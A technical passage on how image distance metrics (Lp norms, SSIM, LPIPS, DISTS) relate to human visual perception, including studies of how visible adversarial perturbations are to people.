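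Wang and Bovik added noise of uniform strength to a photograph, and it looked severe on the face and other smooth areas but was negligible in textured ones. In another demonstration, they sorted the pixels of a photograph by brightness and rearranged the pixels of a noisy copy in the same way. The distance between the two images stayed the same because each pixel was still compared with the same pixel in the other image. But sorting replaced the photograph's detail with a smooth gradient, and the noise looked much stronger.

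The visibility of a perturbation also depends on how it relates to the image. Wang and Bovik constructed an error that correlated perfectly with one photograph, then added it to both that photograph and another. The distortion looked much stronger in the second photograph, where the error introduced a new pattern, than in the first, where it mainly changed the contrast of the existing one.

HDR-VDP also includes thresholds for detecting striped patches on three parts of a portrait: hair so dark it had almost no visible texture, the face, and a strongly patterned band. The experimenters wanted to show that sensitivity depends less on spatial frequency where the picture is busy. However, the regions also differed greatly in luminance, so masking is not the only possible cause of differences between them.

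### Where the observer is looking

Sharp vision is limited to a small area around the point of gaze. Watson (1987) proposed a way to measure the loss elsewhere, using striped patches, each twice the size of the last. The experimenter measures contrast sensitivity at the centre of gaze and at a second point, then shifts one of the resulting curves along a logarithmic frequency axis until it matches the other. The size of the shift shows how much coarser a pattern must be at the second point to be equally visible.

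An Lp distance gives every pixel the same weight, wherever the observer looks. This matters most in experiments with short viewing times, because an observer with more time can look directly at each part of the image in turn.

### Norms inside models of vision

All of these problems arise from applying the norm to raw pixel values. Models of human vision also combine local differences with a power sum, but they first convert the values into something closer to what the eye responds to. A simple model calculates

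V = (|r₁|^β + |r₂|^β + … + |rₙ|^β)^(1/β)

where rᵢ is the difference in contrast at point i after weighting for spatial frequency, and V is 1 at the detection threshold. This is an Lp norm with p equal to β.

Much of the evidence for such models comes from ModelFest, in which several laboratories measured contrast thresholds for the same 43 greyscale patterns. In *Visual detection of spatial contrast patterns*, Watson (2000) fitted five models to the data. The best one passed the image through many filters, each tuned to a particular position, frequency and orientation. Three simpler or similar models, including two based on power sums, also gave what Watson called "remarkably good fits". The Peak Contrast model did not fit as well. It uses only the largest contrast in a pattern, much as L-infinity uses only the largest value in a perturbation.

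Ramirez and Watson, in *A Standard Observer for Spatial Vision*, found the best compromise between accuracy and simplicity with β at about 2.9 and no separate filters. The exponent determines how much a larger pattern gains in visibility. If the area doubles, the sum doubles, and the threshold contrast falls by a factor of 2^(1/β):

| Exponent | Fall in threshold contrast when the area doubles |
|---|---|
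| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 2.9 | 21% |
| 4 | 16% |
| Infinity | 0% |

Other experiments favour an exponent of 4. Baldwin and Meese mapped how each participant's sensitivity varied across the visual field, then raised the contrast of their patterns where sensitivity was low. With that correction, a fourth-root rule described how thresholds fell as the patterns grew, at the centre of gaze, near it and farther out. They explain the rule with a model in which the visual system squares its responses, adds noise and attends to the expected extent of the pattern. The exponent therefore describes how thresholds change, and need not mean that the brain computes a fourth power.

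Watson (2006), in *The Spatial Standard Observer*, turned the ModelFest work into a tool for finding blemishes on display panels. It compares two greyscale images and gives their difference in JNDs. Besides the power sum, it includes lower sensitivity to diagonal patterns and a window that limits the area. Its sensitivity curve has the form

S(f) = sech((f/f₀)^p) − a · sech(f/f₁)

where sech is a bell-shaped function that equals 1 at zero, f₀ and f₁ set the frequency scales, and p here sets the shape of the curve. The subtracted term lowers sensitivity to coarse patterns, which produces the peak. The basic version is limited to images up to 2 degrees wide, about a third of the width of a 256-pixel picture seen from 60 cm on the monitor described earlier.

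The ModelFest patterns had plain backgrounds, so good fits to them support frequency weighting and power sums but provide little evidence about masking. Rohaly, Ahumada and Watson tested all three on the detection of objects in natural scenes. They compared raw pixel differences, differences weighted by contrast sensitivity, and a model with masking, and combined the values from each by root mean square, by a power sum with exponent 4, and by the maximum. The masking model with exponent 4 predicted detection best. Models designed for a few gratings are of little help with photographs, so Watson and Solomon (1997) developed a masking model that can take any image as input.

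More recently, Saini and colleagues kept the Euclidean formula and changed only its input. On TID2013, ordinary PSNR has a rank correlation of 0.687 with human ratings. Euclidean distance over all 384 features from an early layer of DINOv2, a vision network trained on unlabelled images, scored slightly lower, at 0.660. Keeping only the 64 directions in feature space that most affect the network's output raised the correlation to 0.857, a far larger change than switching from pixels to network features had made.

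### Contrast sensitivity and masking in current vision networks

If human contrast sensitivity and masking are good adaptations to natural scenes, networks trained on natural images might develop them too. Cai and colleagues tested 45 such networks by comparing their internal responses to two images, such as a plain field and the same field with a striped patch. They used the angle between the responses as their measure of difference because it agreed with human data better than L1 or L2 distance did. If a network matched human vision, this angle would be about the same at every human threshold and would grow steadily with contrast.

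None of the networks followed the human contrast sensitivity curve. DINOv2 was most sensitive at intermediate frequencies, as people are, but OpenCLIP, which was trained on images with captions, responded very inconsistently across frequencies. Both came surprisingly close to human data on masking, where some versions equalled or beat ColorVideoVDP, a metric built explicitly on human vision. ColorVideoVDP was better on almost all the detection tests. Larger networks were not reliably closer to human vision.

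Cai and colleagues suggest that training images are full of textures that mask other patterns, but rarely contain barely visible patterns on plain backgrounds. Saini and colleagues found that their DINOv2-based distance also matched human vision in some ways but not others. Its sensitivity to a grating fell as the contrast of the surrounding texture rose, with a rank correlation of −0.89, and like people, it was less sensitive to fine diagonal stripes than to horizontal and vertical ones. But its sensitivity to brightness patterns peaked at a lower frequency than human sensitivity does. A distance built on such a network may therefore predict well how visible noise is on grass, but predict poorly when a faint pattern becomes visible on a clear sky.

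## Computing structural and learned perceptual distances

SSIM and LPIPS measure the difference between two images, but unlike Lp distance, they weight a pixel change according to the pixels around it. SSIM in effect divides squared differences by the brightness and contrast of the neighbourhood, while LPIPS compares a neural network's responses to the two images. Both have settings that can change the score for the same pair of images.

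### SSIM step by step

Wang and colleagues reasoned that lighting affects the brightness of a surface in a picture but not the shape of the object. They therefore compared average brightness and contrast separately from the pattern that remains when both are removed.

The calculation starts with a small window at the same position in both images. The standard window is 11 by 11 pixels, with weights that fall away from the centre along a Gaussian curve whose standard deviation is 1.5 pixels. For images A and B, the window gives two means (μA and μB), two standard deviations (σA and σB) and a covariance (σAB), which is positive when both images become lighter and darker in the same places. Three terms compare these numbers:

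- brightness: l = (2μAμB + C₁) / (μA² + μB² + C₁)
- contrast: c = (2σAσB + C₂) / (σA² + σB² + C₂)
- structure: s = (σAB + C₃) / (σAσB + C₃)

SSIM for the window is l × c × s. All three terms are 1 when the two patches are identical. The structure term, s, is close to an ordinary correlation coefficient, so it can be negative where light and dark have swapped.

The constants prevent division by numbers near zero. Their usual values are C₁ = (0.01L)², C₂ = (0.03L)² and C₃ = C₂/2, where L is the width of the range of pixel values. For values from 0 to 255, C₁ is 6.5 and C₂ is 58.5. Wang and colleagues call the choice of 0.01 and 0.03 "somewhat arbitrary" and found that other values made little difference. An earlier version without constants was unstable in nearly flat regions. Setting C₃ to half of C₂ also lets the contrast and structure terms merge into one:

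cs = (2σAB + C₂) / (σA² + σB² + C₂)

The window then moves across the image one pixel at a time, and the final score is the unweighted average over all positions. Severe damage to a small area therefore has little effect on the score. If SSIM is 0.4 over 1% of the image and 1 everywhere else, the average is 0.994.

### Two changes with the same squared error

In one example, a patch has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. One copy has 10 added to every pixel. Another has added random noise that is uncorrelated with the patch and has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. Both copies have a mean squared error of 100.

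| | 10 added everywhere | Noise added |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 110 | 100 |
| Variance | 400 | 500 |
| Covariance with the original | 400 | 400 |
| Brightness term | 22,006.5 / 22,106.5 = 0.995 | 1 |
| Contrast and structure | 1 | 858.5 / 958.5 = 0.896 |
| SSIM | 0.995 | 0.896 |

Rearranging the formulas shows where the gap comes from:

1 − l = (μA − μB)² / (μA² + μB² + C₁)

1 − cs = (variance of the perturbation) / (σA² + σB² + C₂)

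The two numerators add up to the mean squared error in the window, so SSIM splits that error into a brightness part and a pattern part and divides each by a different quantity. In the example, both numerators are 100, but the divisors are about 22,107 for the brightening and 959 for the noise, so the noise lowers the score 23 times as much.

The second divisor also gives SSIM a form of masking. The same noise lowers SSIM to 0.40 on a nearly smooth patch with a standard deviation of 2, but only to 0.97 on a strongly textured patch with a standard deviation of 40. The L2 distance is the same in both cases.

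Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect with altered versions of a photograph of a boat, all with a mean squared error of about 210. SSIM is 0.990 for the brightened version and 0.917 for the one with stretched contrast, but 0.775 for scattered black and white pixels, 0.705 for blur and 0.695 for JPEG compression.

*Understanding SSIM* (2020) treats SSIM's close relation to squared error as a reason to doubt that SSIM is a perceptual measure at all. It cites Dosselmann and Yang, who removed SSIM's constants, compared it with squared error over the same windows, and found a strong association, with R² between 0.93 and 1. But two measures can be strongly associated across a set of images and still disagree widely about particular ones, as the boat shows. Here the disagreements come from SSIM's division by local brightness and contrast.

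### Why 1 minus SSIM grows with the square of a change

Since SSIM is 1 for identical images, researchers often use 1 − SSIM as a distance. Both formulas above have a squared difference on top, so doubling a small perturbation roughly quadruples this distance. The table shows the result for increasing amounts of noise on the same patch:

| Standard deviation of the noise | SSIM | 1 − SSIM | √(1 − SSIM) |
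|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.085 |
| 5 | 0.972 | 0.028 | 0.168 |
| 10 | 0.896 | 0.104 | 0.323 |
| 20 | 0.682 | 0.318 | 0.564 |
| 40 | 0.349 | 0.651 | 0.807 |

L2 doubles from each row to the next, while 1 − SSIM nearly quadruples at first but only doubles between the last two rows, because the noise also increases the divisor. For small changes, the square root of 1 − SSIM grows in proportion to L2, so it is the fairer quantity to plot against L2. Taking the root changes averages and straight-line fits but not rank correlations. It also keeps small drops in SSIM from looking negligible. On this patch, a drop from 1 to 0.99 takes almost a third as much noise as a drop from 1 to 0.90.

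### Multi-scale and complex-wavelet versions

Multi-scale SSIM (MS-SSIM) repeats the comparison at five resolutions, each half the previous one. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (Venkataramanan, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard form, which compares contrast and structure at every resolution but brightness only at the coarsest, then raises each result to a fixed power and multiplies them together. The usual powers give the least weight to the full-resolution image and the most to the middle scale. Pixel-sized grain that disappears when the image shrinks therefore lowers the score less than it does under ordinary SSIM.

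The powers are not whole numbers. *Understanding SSIM* points out that raising a negative structure term to such a power gives a complex number, and that most programming languages return an undefined result instead. MS-SSIM also needs fairly large images. A 32 by 32 pixel image is only 2 by 2 at the fifth scale, much smaller than the window, so users have to enlarge it or drop some scales.

Complex-wavelet SSIM (CW-SSIM) is designed to tolerate small shifts and rotations. It replaces pixel values with wavelet coefficients, complex numbers that record how strong a local striped pattern is and where its stripes fall (its phase). For coefficients aᵢ and bᵢ from the two images, the score is

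(2|Σ aᵢbᵢ*| + K) / (Σ|aᵢ|² + Σ|bᵢ|² + K)

where * marks the complex conjugate and K is a small constant. A slight shift turns the phases of neighbouring coefficients by nearly the same amount. The absolute value in the numerator discards a turn that all the coefficients share, so the score stays close to 1. This tolerance is not always welcome. *Understanding SSIM* gives the example of a game designer, who usually wants edges to be exactly where they were drawn.

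### LPIPS step by step

LPIPS uses a network that has already learned another task, usually naming the object in a photograph. Each layer of such a network applies many filters across the image, and each filter produces a map of responses called a channel. Zhang and colleagues used three networks, AlexNet, VGG and SqueezeNet, and compared responses at several layers of each. The calculation has four steps:

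1. At each position in a layer, list the responses of all the channels and divide the list by its Euclidean length, so that its length becomes 1.
2. Subtract one image's list from the other's, multiply each difference by that channel's weight, then square the results and add them up.
3. Average over all positions in the layer.
4. Add up the averages for all the layers.

In symbols,

d(x, x₀) = Σₗ (1/HₗWₗ) Σₕ,ᵥ ‖wₗ ⊙ (ŷₗₕᵥ − ŷ₀ₗₕᵥ)‖₂²

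where l is the layer, Hₗ and Wₗ are its height and width, h and v give the position, ŷ and ŷ₀ are the lists of length 1, wₗ holds the weights, and ⊙ means multiplication channel by channel.

Suppose a layer has two channels, and at one position they respond with 3 and 4 to the original image and with 4 and 3 to the altered one. Both lists have length 5, so step 1 divides them by 5 to give (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). With weights of 1, the squared differences add up to 0.08. If the altered image had produced 6 and 8, the result would have been zero, because step 1 removes any change that multiplies all the responses by the same factor.

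LPIPS is closely related to L2 distance. *Locally Adaptive Structure and Texture Similarity for Image Quality Assessment* (2021) expresses LPIPS as a weighted mean squared error between normalised response maps. For small changes to an image, it therefore grows roughly with the square of the change's size, as 1 − SSIM does.

Zhang and colleagues fitted the weights to human choices. Their training set has about 151,000 examples, each with a patch of 64 by 64 pixels and two distorted versions of it. Two people per example said which version was closer to the original. A small second network receives the two LPIPS distances and predicts the answer, and training adjusts the weights to improve this prediction. The image network stays fixed in the standard version. The weights can't be negative, because a larger difference in one channel should never make two images count as closer. There are 1,472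 weights with VGG and 1,152 with AlexNet. About half of the AlexNet weights ended up at zero, including 80% of those in the first layer but only 28% in the last.

The unweighted version sets every weight to 1. Step 2 then gives 2(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between the two lists, so the metric is equivalent to a cosine distance. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) uses this version because it needs no human data, and also takes the square root of the total. An unweighted distance of 0.25 under the original formula therefore becomes 0.5, so two papers can report different "LPIPS" values for the same pair of images.

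### Metrics for texture, layout and content

SSIM and LPIPS compare responses position by position, so they can give a large distance to two photographs of the same lawn whose blades of grass are in different places, although people see almost the same thing. *Image Quality Assessment: Unifying Structure and Texture Similarity* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2020) introduces Deep Image Structure and Texture Similarity (DISTS), a metric designed for such cases. The paper shows a picture of grass, a JPEG-compressed copy and a new sample of the same grass. People rated the new sample as better than the JPEG, but eight existing metrics, including PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS, ranked the JPEG higher.

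DISTS applies formulas like those of SSIM to the channels of VGG, but over the whole image instead of small windows. For each channel it calculates

texture: l = (2μxμy + c₁) / (μx² + μy² + c₁)

structure: s = (2σxy + c₂) / (σx² + σy² + c₂)

where the means, variances and covariance cover every position in the channel. The distance is 1 − Σ(αl + βs), with separate weights α and β for each channel that together add up to 1. If someone replaces a texture with a fresh sample, the channel averages barely change, so the texture terms stay near 1. The structure terms fall, because the details no longer line up. The size of the penalty thus depends on how much weight the structure terms carry. Ding and colleagues chose the weights to match human quality ratings and, at the same time, to keep the distance small between patches cut from the same texture.

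To check that averages are enough to describe a texture, they adjusted random images until all 1,475 channel averages matched those of a real texture. The results looked similar to the originals. VGG normally keeps only the largest response in each block, which can create false patterns, so they replaced this step with a smoother form of averaging. They also added the image itself as an extra layer, so that two different images can't have a distance of zero.

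DreamSim (Fu, Tamir and colleagues, 2023) is meant to measure how similar two whole images are, including their layout, the poses of people and animals, and their content. It was trained on about 20,000 sets of three images, each set generated by a text-to-image model from a single category prompt. People chose which of two images was more like the third, and the researchers kept only the sets on which everyone agreed. The metric passes each image through three large vision networks (DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP), joins their outputs into one list and takes the cosine distance between the two images' lists. Training adjusts the networks slightly to fit the human choices. Because the images in each set are visibly different, a small DreamSim distance means that two images have similar layout and content, but a viewer may still be able to tell them apart.

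Other recent metrics, including the DINOv2-based distance described earlier (Saini et al., 2026), depend less on human choices. The Perceptual Information Metric (PIM), for example, learns from video frames taken moments apart, on the principle that useful features should persist between them.

### Settings that change the score

The most common mistake is using the wrong range of pixel values. If the pixels run from 0 to 1 but the SSIM program is set for 0 to 255, its constants are far too large, and the noisy patch in the example scores 0.99997 instead of 0.896. The published LPIPS code takes values from −1 to 1. If a user supplies values from 0 to 1 without converting them, the network receives an image in which black has become mid-grey and the contrast is halved.

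Resolution matters because the SSIM window and the network's filters have fixed sizes in pixels. The recommended procedure for SSIM first shrinks any image whose shorter side exceeds 256 pixels. Averaging blocks of 2 by 2 pixels halves the standard deviation of random noise, which raises SSIM in the example from 0.896 to 0.972 if the patch's own pattern is coarse enough to survive the averaging. Many programs shrink only by whole-number factors, and Venkataramanan and colleagues note that under a common rule the factor jumps between image heights of 510 and 520 pixels.

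*Understanding SSIM* shows that the structure term can change greatly with resolution. It compares a smooth black-to-white gradient with its mirror image. The structure term is 0.86 when the gradient is 256 pixels wide, −0.10 at 64 pixels and −0.90 at 16. At 256 pixels, each window is so nearly flat that the constant keeps the term high despite the reversal.

Most SSIM programs convert colour images to greyscale, so they give a perfect score to two images that differ in colour but have the same grey values. Some video tools instead calculate 0.8 times the SSIM of the brightness channel plus 0.1 times the SSIM of each of two colour channels. If brightness is unchanged and both colour channels score 0.5, the greyscale version gives 1 and the weighted version gives 0.9.

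Programs also differ in the shape of the window and in how they handle the edges. Some drop every position where the window would extend past the image. In a 32-by-32-pixel image, this leaves 484 of the 1,024 positions, all in the middle. Venkataramanan and colleagues ran 13 versions of SSIM on the same TID2013 images with default settings, and the scores had rank correlations with human ratings ranging from 0.605 to 0.755. They credit the best results to the versions that shrink the image first.

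The choice of network can matter even more for LPIPS. The German organisation appliedAI altered photographs to fool a VGG network and compared their LPIPS scores with those of photographs that had similar perturbations but did not fool any network. The two sets of scores differed by 0.181 when LPIPS used VGG, but by only 0.005 when it used AlexNet. An LPIPS value is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper names the network.

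### Why a score has no built-in visibility threshold

People can't see changes to an image below a certain threshold. These metrics have no such threshold, because almost any change to the pixels moves the score at least slightly. Fitting LPIPS to human judgments doesn't add one, because people judged which of two patches was closer to the original, not whether they could see a change. Multiplying all the LPIPS distances by ten would preserve every ranking, and the small second network could learn to predict the same answers from the larger numbers.

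A researcher has to get the visibility threshold from other human data. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues first measured how poor an image's rating in TID2013 had to be before observers picked out the altered image 75% of the time. The threshold was 0.44 on a scale from 0 (no visible distortion) to 1 (the worst in the database). For each metric, they then fitted a curve of the form a·dᵇ to predict the rating from the distance d, and found the distance that corresponds to 0.44. This was 0.016 for SSIM expressed as a distance, 0.017 for both LPIPS and DISTS, and 3.09 for PIM. If the networks and resolutions were comparable, the nearly lossless JPEG described earlier, with an LPIPS of 0.006, would be invisible, and the adversarial perturbation, with a mean LPIPS of 0.067, would be visible.

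Alabau-Bosque and colleagues describe changes below these values as imperceptible, which is too strong. Each curve is an average over 24 kinds of distortion, and people may notice some of them well below the average threshold. The same cut-offs did not reproduce human thresholds for small shifts and rotations. Laidlaw and colleagues allow for part of this problem by noting that their perceptibility threshold may depend on the image.

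A single SSIM cut-off can be too strict for some pairs of images and too lenient for others. A plain black square and a plain square with a pixel value of 2 have an SSIM of 0.62, although *Understanding SSIM* reports that the difference is hard to see. A white square and a light grey one with a pixel value of 225 have an SSIM of 0.992, although the grey square gives off about a quarter less light. With a cut-off of 0.99, the first pair would count as different and the second as the same.

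Converting scores into predicted human ratings doesn't remove the difficulty, because the conversion may not work on other material. Venkataramanan and colleagues fitted a curve to predict ratings from SSIM on one database and tested it on others, with all ratings scaled from 0 to 1. On the LIVE photographs, the typical error was 0.116 for a curve fitted to those photographs, 0.147 for one fitted to TID2013, and 0.718 for one fitted to a set of Netflix videos.

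## Testing whether equally visible changes get equal distances

If a distance measure tracks visibility, it should put all changes that people only just notice at the same distance from the original photograph. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) tested this by measuring how large each of ten kinds of change had to be for people to notice it. Sen and colleagues (2020) used those participants' answers to calculate how far several distance measures fall short of this requirement.

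### Ten ways to change a photograph

The photographs showed a panda, a macaw and a cat. Each was 299 by 299 pixels, which makes 268,203 values. In eight of the ten kinds of change, Sen and colleagues chose a set of values and moved all of them by the same amount, a. Values below 128 went up and the others went down, so none could leave the range while a was 128 or less. The eight sets were:

- one red value, either at the centre or at a random position
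- 288 red values, either scattered or around the animal's eyes
- all three colours of 96 pixels (288 values), either scattered or in a central box of 8 by 12 pixels
- a central box of 101 by 101 pixels (30,603 values)
- the whole picture

The last two kinds came from standard attacks, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD). Both use a classifier's gradients to calculate a pattern of changes that spreads over the picture.

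When s values each change by a, the Lp distance is a·s^(1/p). L1 is therefore a·s, L2 is a√s, and L-infinity is a.

Sen and colleagues recruited 68 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants pressed the right arrow key to strengthen the change to a picture by one step and the left arrow key to weaken it. They stopped when the picture became just noticeably different from the original. To compare the two, they had to remember the original or return to it with the left key. They could give up if they still saw no difference at 128.

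Four of the 34 trials tested attention. In these, the picture stayed the same until the 20th step and then suddenly became very noisy. Sen and colleagues kept only the 42 people who stopped between steps 18 and 22 in all four trials. This also removed anyone who reported a difference in the first 17 steps, when there was none.

The table gives some of the median thresholds, with L1 and L2 calculated from them. All distances use the 0 to 255 scale.

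| Photograph and change | L-infinity | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda, 288 scattered red values | 57.5 | 976 | 16,560 |
| Panda, 96 scattered pixels in all colours | 31 | 526 | 8,928 |
| Panda, large box | 6 | 1,050 | 183,618 |
| Panda, whole picture | 9.5 | 4,920 | 2,547,929 |
| Panda, FGSM noise | 4 | about 2,065 | 1,068,581 |
| Cat, 288 scattered red values | 62 | 1,052 | 17,856 |
| Cat, 288 red values around the eyes | 37 | 628 | 10,656 |
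| Cat, small box | 35 | 594 | 10,080 |
| Cat, large box | 12 | 2,099 | 367,236 |

If Lp distance tracked human perception, all the distances in a column would be equal for a given photograph. For the panda, the largest distance is 14 times the smallest under L-infinity, 9 times under L2 and 285 times under L1.

In the 2020 paper, observers typically noticed the small colour box on the cat at an L-infinity distance of 35, but they noticed the FGSM noise on the panda at 4. A common budget of 8 would therefore allow visible noise while excluding box changes between 8 and 35, which people typically don't notice. Inception V3 classifies the cat as a lynx once the box's change reaches 20, before observers typically see it.

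This example involves two photographs, so on its own it rules out only a single budget for every photograph. The comparisons within one photograph refute Sen and colleagues' hypothesis, which allows each photograph its own threshold. The example also depends on the norm. Under L2, the cat's box became noticeable at 594 and the panda's noise at about 2,065, so people now seem more sensitive to the box.

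### Results that rule out every exponent

Changing p cannot fix these mismatches. Two changes that move the same number of values by the same amount are equal in every Lp distance, so if one of these distances tracked perception, people would notice both changes at the same value of a. In the cat image, people noticed a change to 288 red values at a = 37 when the values were around the eyes, but at a = 62 when they were scattered. Sen and colleagues had expected this difference because people look at eyes.

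The panda image gave a similar result for colour. Observers noticed changes to 288 scattered values at 57.5 when all the values were red, but at 31 when they were the red, green and blue values of 96 pixels. Both differences remain significant after correction for the preprint's nine tests.

Changing more values by the same amount should also make a change easier to notice, whatever the exponent. In the panda picture, observers noticed the change to the large box at 6 but the change to the whole picture only at 9.5. A change of 8 to the whole picture was therefore harder to see than a change of 6 to the box, even though it is larger in every Lp distance because it alters every value in the box by more than 6. Sen and colleagues suggest that the edge of the box stood out against the black and white animal. The whole-picture change has no such edge and mostly reduces contrast, because it lightens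 dark values and darkens light ones.

Other pairs fit a power sum well. With p at about 2.8, the threshold changes to the panda's 96 scattered pixels and to its large box would have the same distance. This is close to the exponent of 2.9 that Ramirez and Watson found for simple patterns, although they applied it to contrast after weighting by spatial frequency. But no exponent can make the threshold distances equal for the large box and the whole picture.

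### The ratio score

To express the mismatch as one number, Sen and colleagues divide the largest distance at a just noticeable change by the smallest:

κ(d) = max d(x₀ + aᵥv, x₀) / min d(x₀ + aᵥv, x₀)

Here x₀ is the original photograph, v is the kind of change, aᵥ is the amount at which people notice it, and the maximum and minimum cover all ten kinds. A perfect measure scores 1. Testing more kinds of change could raise the score but not lower it, so the score from ten kinds is a lower bound.

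Besides pixel norms, they tested SSIM, earth mover's distance and network features. Earth mover's distance is the least total movement of pixel values that turns one image's histogram into the other's. For network features, they took each image's 2,048 values from the last hidden layer of Inception V3 and calculated norms of the difference between the two vectors.

Some observers gave up without noticing a change, so Sen and colleagues estimated each threshold in two ways. They took the median of the answers from observers who did notice a change, and the first quartile of all answers, with each give-up counted as an infinitely large answer.

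| Measure | Panda, median | Macaw, median | Cat, median | Panda, quartile | Macaw, quartile | Cat, quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 73,853 | 499,559 | 46,460 | 84,379 | 23,752 | 31,787 |
| L2 | 142.6 | 95.7 | 89.7 | 163 | 45.9 | 61.4 |
| L3 | 17.8 | 11.9 | 11.2 | 20.3 | 5.7 | 7.6 |
| L-infinity | 14 | 14.3 | 14 | 17.1 | 21.6 | 24.2 |
| Earth mover's distance | 68,457 | 48,210 | 42,919 | 79,777 | 23,300 | 30,031 |
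| 1 − SSIM | 27,913 | 56,933 | 11,786 | 16,353 | 255,502 | 68,609 |
| Network features, L1 | 476 | 854 | 389 | 577 | 442 | 341 |
| Network features, L2 | 512 | 683 | 381 | 704 | 355 | 329 |
| Network features, L-infinity | 575 | 627 | 355 | 496 | 341 | 297 |

The macaw's 499,559 is probably a misprint for 49,559. In every other column, the L1 ratio is about 518 times the L2 ratio, and 518 is the square root of 268,203, the number of values in each picture. The factor arises because the largest distance comes from changing the whole picture and the smallest from changing one value.

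Earth mover's distance scores almost the same as L1 because both add up how far values have moved. The histogram used for earth mover's distance only leaves out where in the picture they moved.

Inception V3's features were at a particular disadvantage because Sen and colleagues had used the same network to calculate the FGSM and PGD patterns. On the macaw, the L2 distance between features was 13.6 for a just-noticeable PGD pattern but only 1.8 for scattered red values. These features also come from a single layer and have no weights fitted to human choices, so the result is weak evidence about LPIPS.

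### How rescaling changes the score

The score is a ratio of distances, so squaring the distance squares the score. Squared L2 would score about 20,300 on the panda instead of 142.6, which is 143 times worse, although it ranks all images exactly as L2 does. A budget of 1,000 under L2 allows the same images as a budget of 1,000,000 under squared L2, so the two measures make the same predictions.

This matters for 1 − SSIM, which grows roughly with the square of a small change. Taking the square root makes the comparison with L2 fairer:

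| Photograph and estimate | L2 | √(1 − SSIM) |
|---|---|---|
| Panda, median | 142.6 | 167 |
| Cat, median | 89.7 | 109 |
| Macaw, median | 95.7 | 239 |
| Panda, quartile | 163 | 128 |
| Cat, quartile | 61.4 | 262 |
| Macaw, quartile | 45.9 | 505 |

Rescaling reduces SSIM's ratio on the panda from 27,913 to 167, close to L2's, and by the quartile estimate SSIM does better than L2. On the cat and the macaw, SSIM still does worse than L2 by both estimates, though only slightly by the median estimate on the cat. The study therefore doesn't show that SSIM is hundreds of times worse than L2, but it does show that all the measures fail, because no rescaling that preserves their rankings can make unequal distances equal.

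The 2019 preprint uses a different score with the same weakness. Sen and colleagues divided each distance by the photograph's distance from a black image, then calculated the standard deviation over all the just noticeable images. L3 had the smallest standard deviation, so they called it the best approximation of those they tested. Squaring the distances improves this score instead of worsening it. On the macaw, the median L2 thresholds were 1,049 for the PGD pattern and 4,402 for the whole picture. If the macaw's distance from black were 62,000, the divided thresholds would be 0.017 and 0.071, and their standard deviation would be 0.027. Squaring them would lower the standard deviation to about 0.002.

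Comparisons between norms are more reliable under either score, because doubling a perturbation doubles its L1, L2, L3 and L-infinity distances alike. L3 or L-infinity has the lowest ratio in every column of the main table, but the size of their advantage over L1 and L2 depends heavily on the changes to a single value.

### Single values, missing answers and three photographs

The two single-value changes determine the L1, L2 and L3 ratios for every photograph, because a change to one value is tiny under these norms even when a is large. These changes also have the poorest data. Observers gave up in 50.8% of trials when the value was at the centre and 51.6% when it was elsewhere, compared with 13.2% across all ten kinds of change.

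Using only the answers from people who noticed something makes the threshold too low. The panda's ratios imply a median of about 34 for one of the single-value changes, but if half the observers saw nothing at 128, the true median must be above 128. With a threshold of 129, the L2 distance of 4,920 for the whole picture would be 38 times the smallest distance instead of 143 times. Missing answers therefore exaggerate the ratios for L1, L2 and L3. They understate the ratio for L-infinity, under which a barely visible change to one value is among the largest distances.

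Changes to single pixel values also help to explain SSIM's poor score. Sen and colleagues used 7-by-7-pixel windows, so one altered pixel affects at most 49 of about 86,000 window positions, while a change to the whole picture affects all of them. Even if SSIM fell to 0.5 in those 49 windows, the average over the picture would fall by only 0.0003.

All of the pixel norms would still fail if both single-value changes were removed. The panda's L2 thresholds in the first table would still differ by a factor of nine, and the macaw's, 1,049 and 4,402, by a factor of four. The tests that rule out every exponent do not use single values.

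Three photographs can refute the claim that some Lp distance works for all photographs, because one counterexample is enough. Estimating how badly the distances fail on photographs in general would take more, because the results vary from one photograph to another. The macaw's L2 ratio is about two thirds of the panda's by one estimate and less than a third by the other.

All participants also saw the trials in the same order, so practice or tiredness could have affected some kinds of change more than others. Differences in caution are less of a problem, because a person who waits for clear evidence will have high thresholds throughout, and the effect largely cancels when one threshold is divided by another.

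### Different attacks with the same budget

A simpler way to test a norm is to give several attacks the same budget and compare how often people notice the changes. In the forced selection task described earlier, from *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (February 2026), ten people chose the 20 most altered of 40 images. All four attacks had an L-infinity budget of 16/255. The table also gives the average size of their perturbations as a fraction of the pixel range.

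| Attack | Average absolute change | Root mean squared change | Images selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 0.054 | 0.057 | 84% |
| SSA-CWA | 0.059 | 0.060 | 54% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 0.038 | 0.044 | 32% |
| M-Attack | 0.030 | 0.036 | 30% |

The budget limits only the largest change, and two of the attacks made much smaller changes on average, so part of the gap in visibility may come from differences in L1 and L2 rather than in arrangement. But this can't explain the first two rows, where SSA-CWA made slightly larger changes than AnyAttack under both L1 and L2, yet people selected its images far less often. The last two rows in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* are a further example, since M-Attack-V2 made larger changes than M-Attack but people selected its images about equally often. That comparison is weaker because, with ten participants,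 the selection rates varied by 8 to 10 percentage points.

Spetter-Goldstein, Ruiz and Bargal (2021), in *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, found a similar range with photographs of faces. Online workers first saw an unaltered face and a heavily altered one. They then judged ten faces one at a time as altered, not altered or impossible to tell. Eleven workers judged each image, and the paper reports how often the most common answer was right. At a nominal budget of 16, the results were:

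| Attack | Average L2 | Average DSSIM | Correct group answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 11.6 | 0.052 | 95% |
| NES | 5.4 | 0.020 | 64% |
| Bandits | 5.8 | 0.024 | 60% |
| SimBA | 4.4 | 0.014 | 55% |

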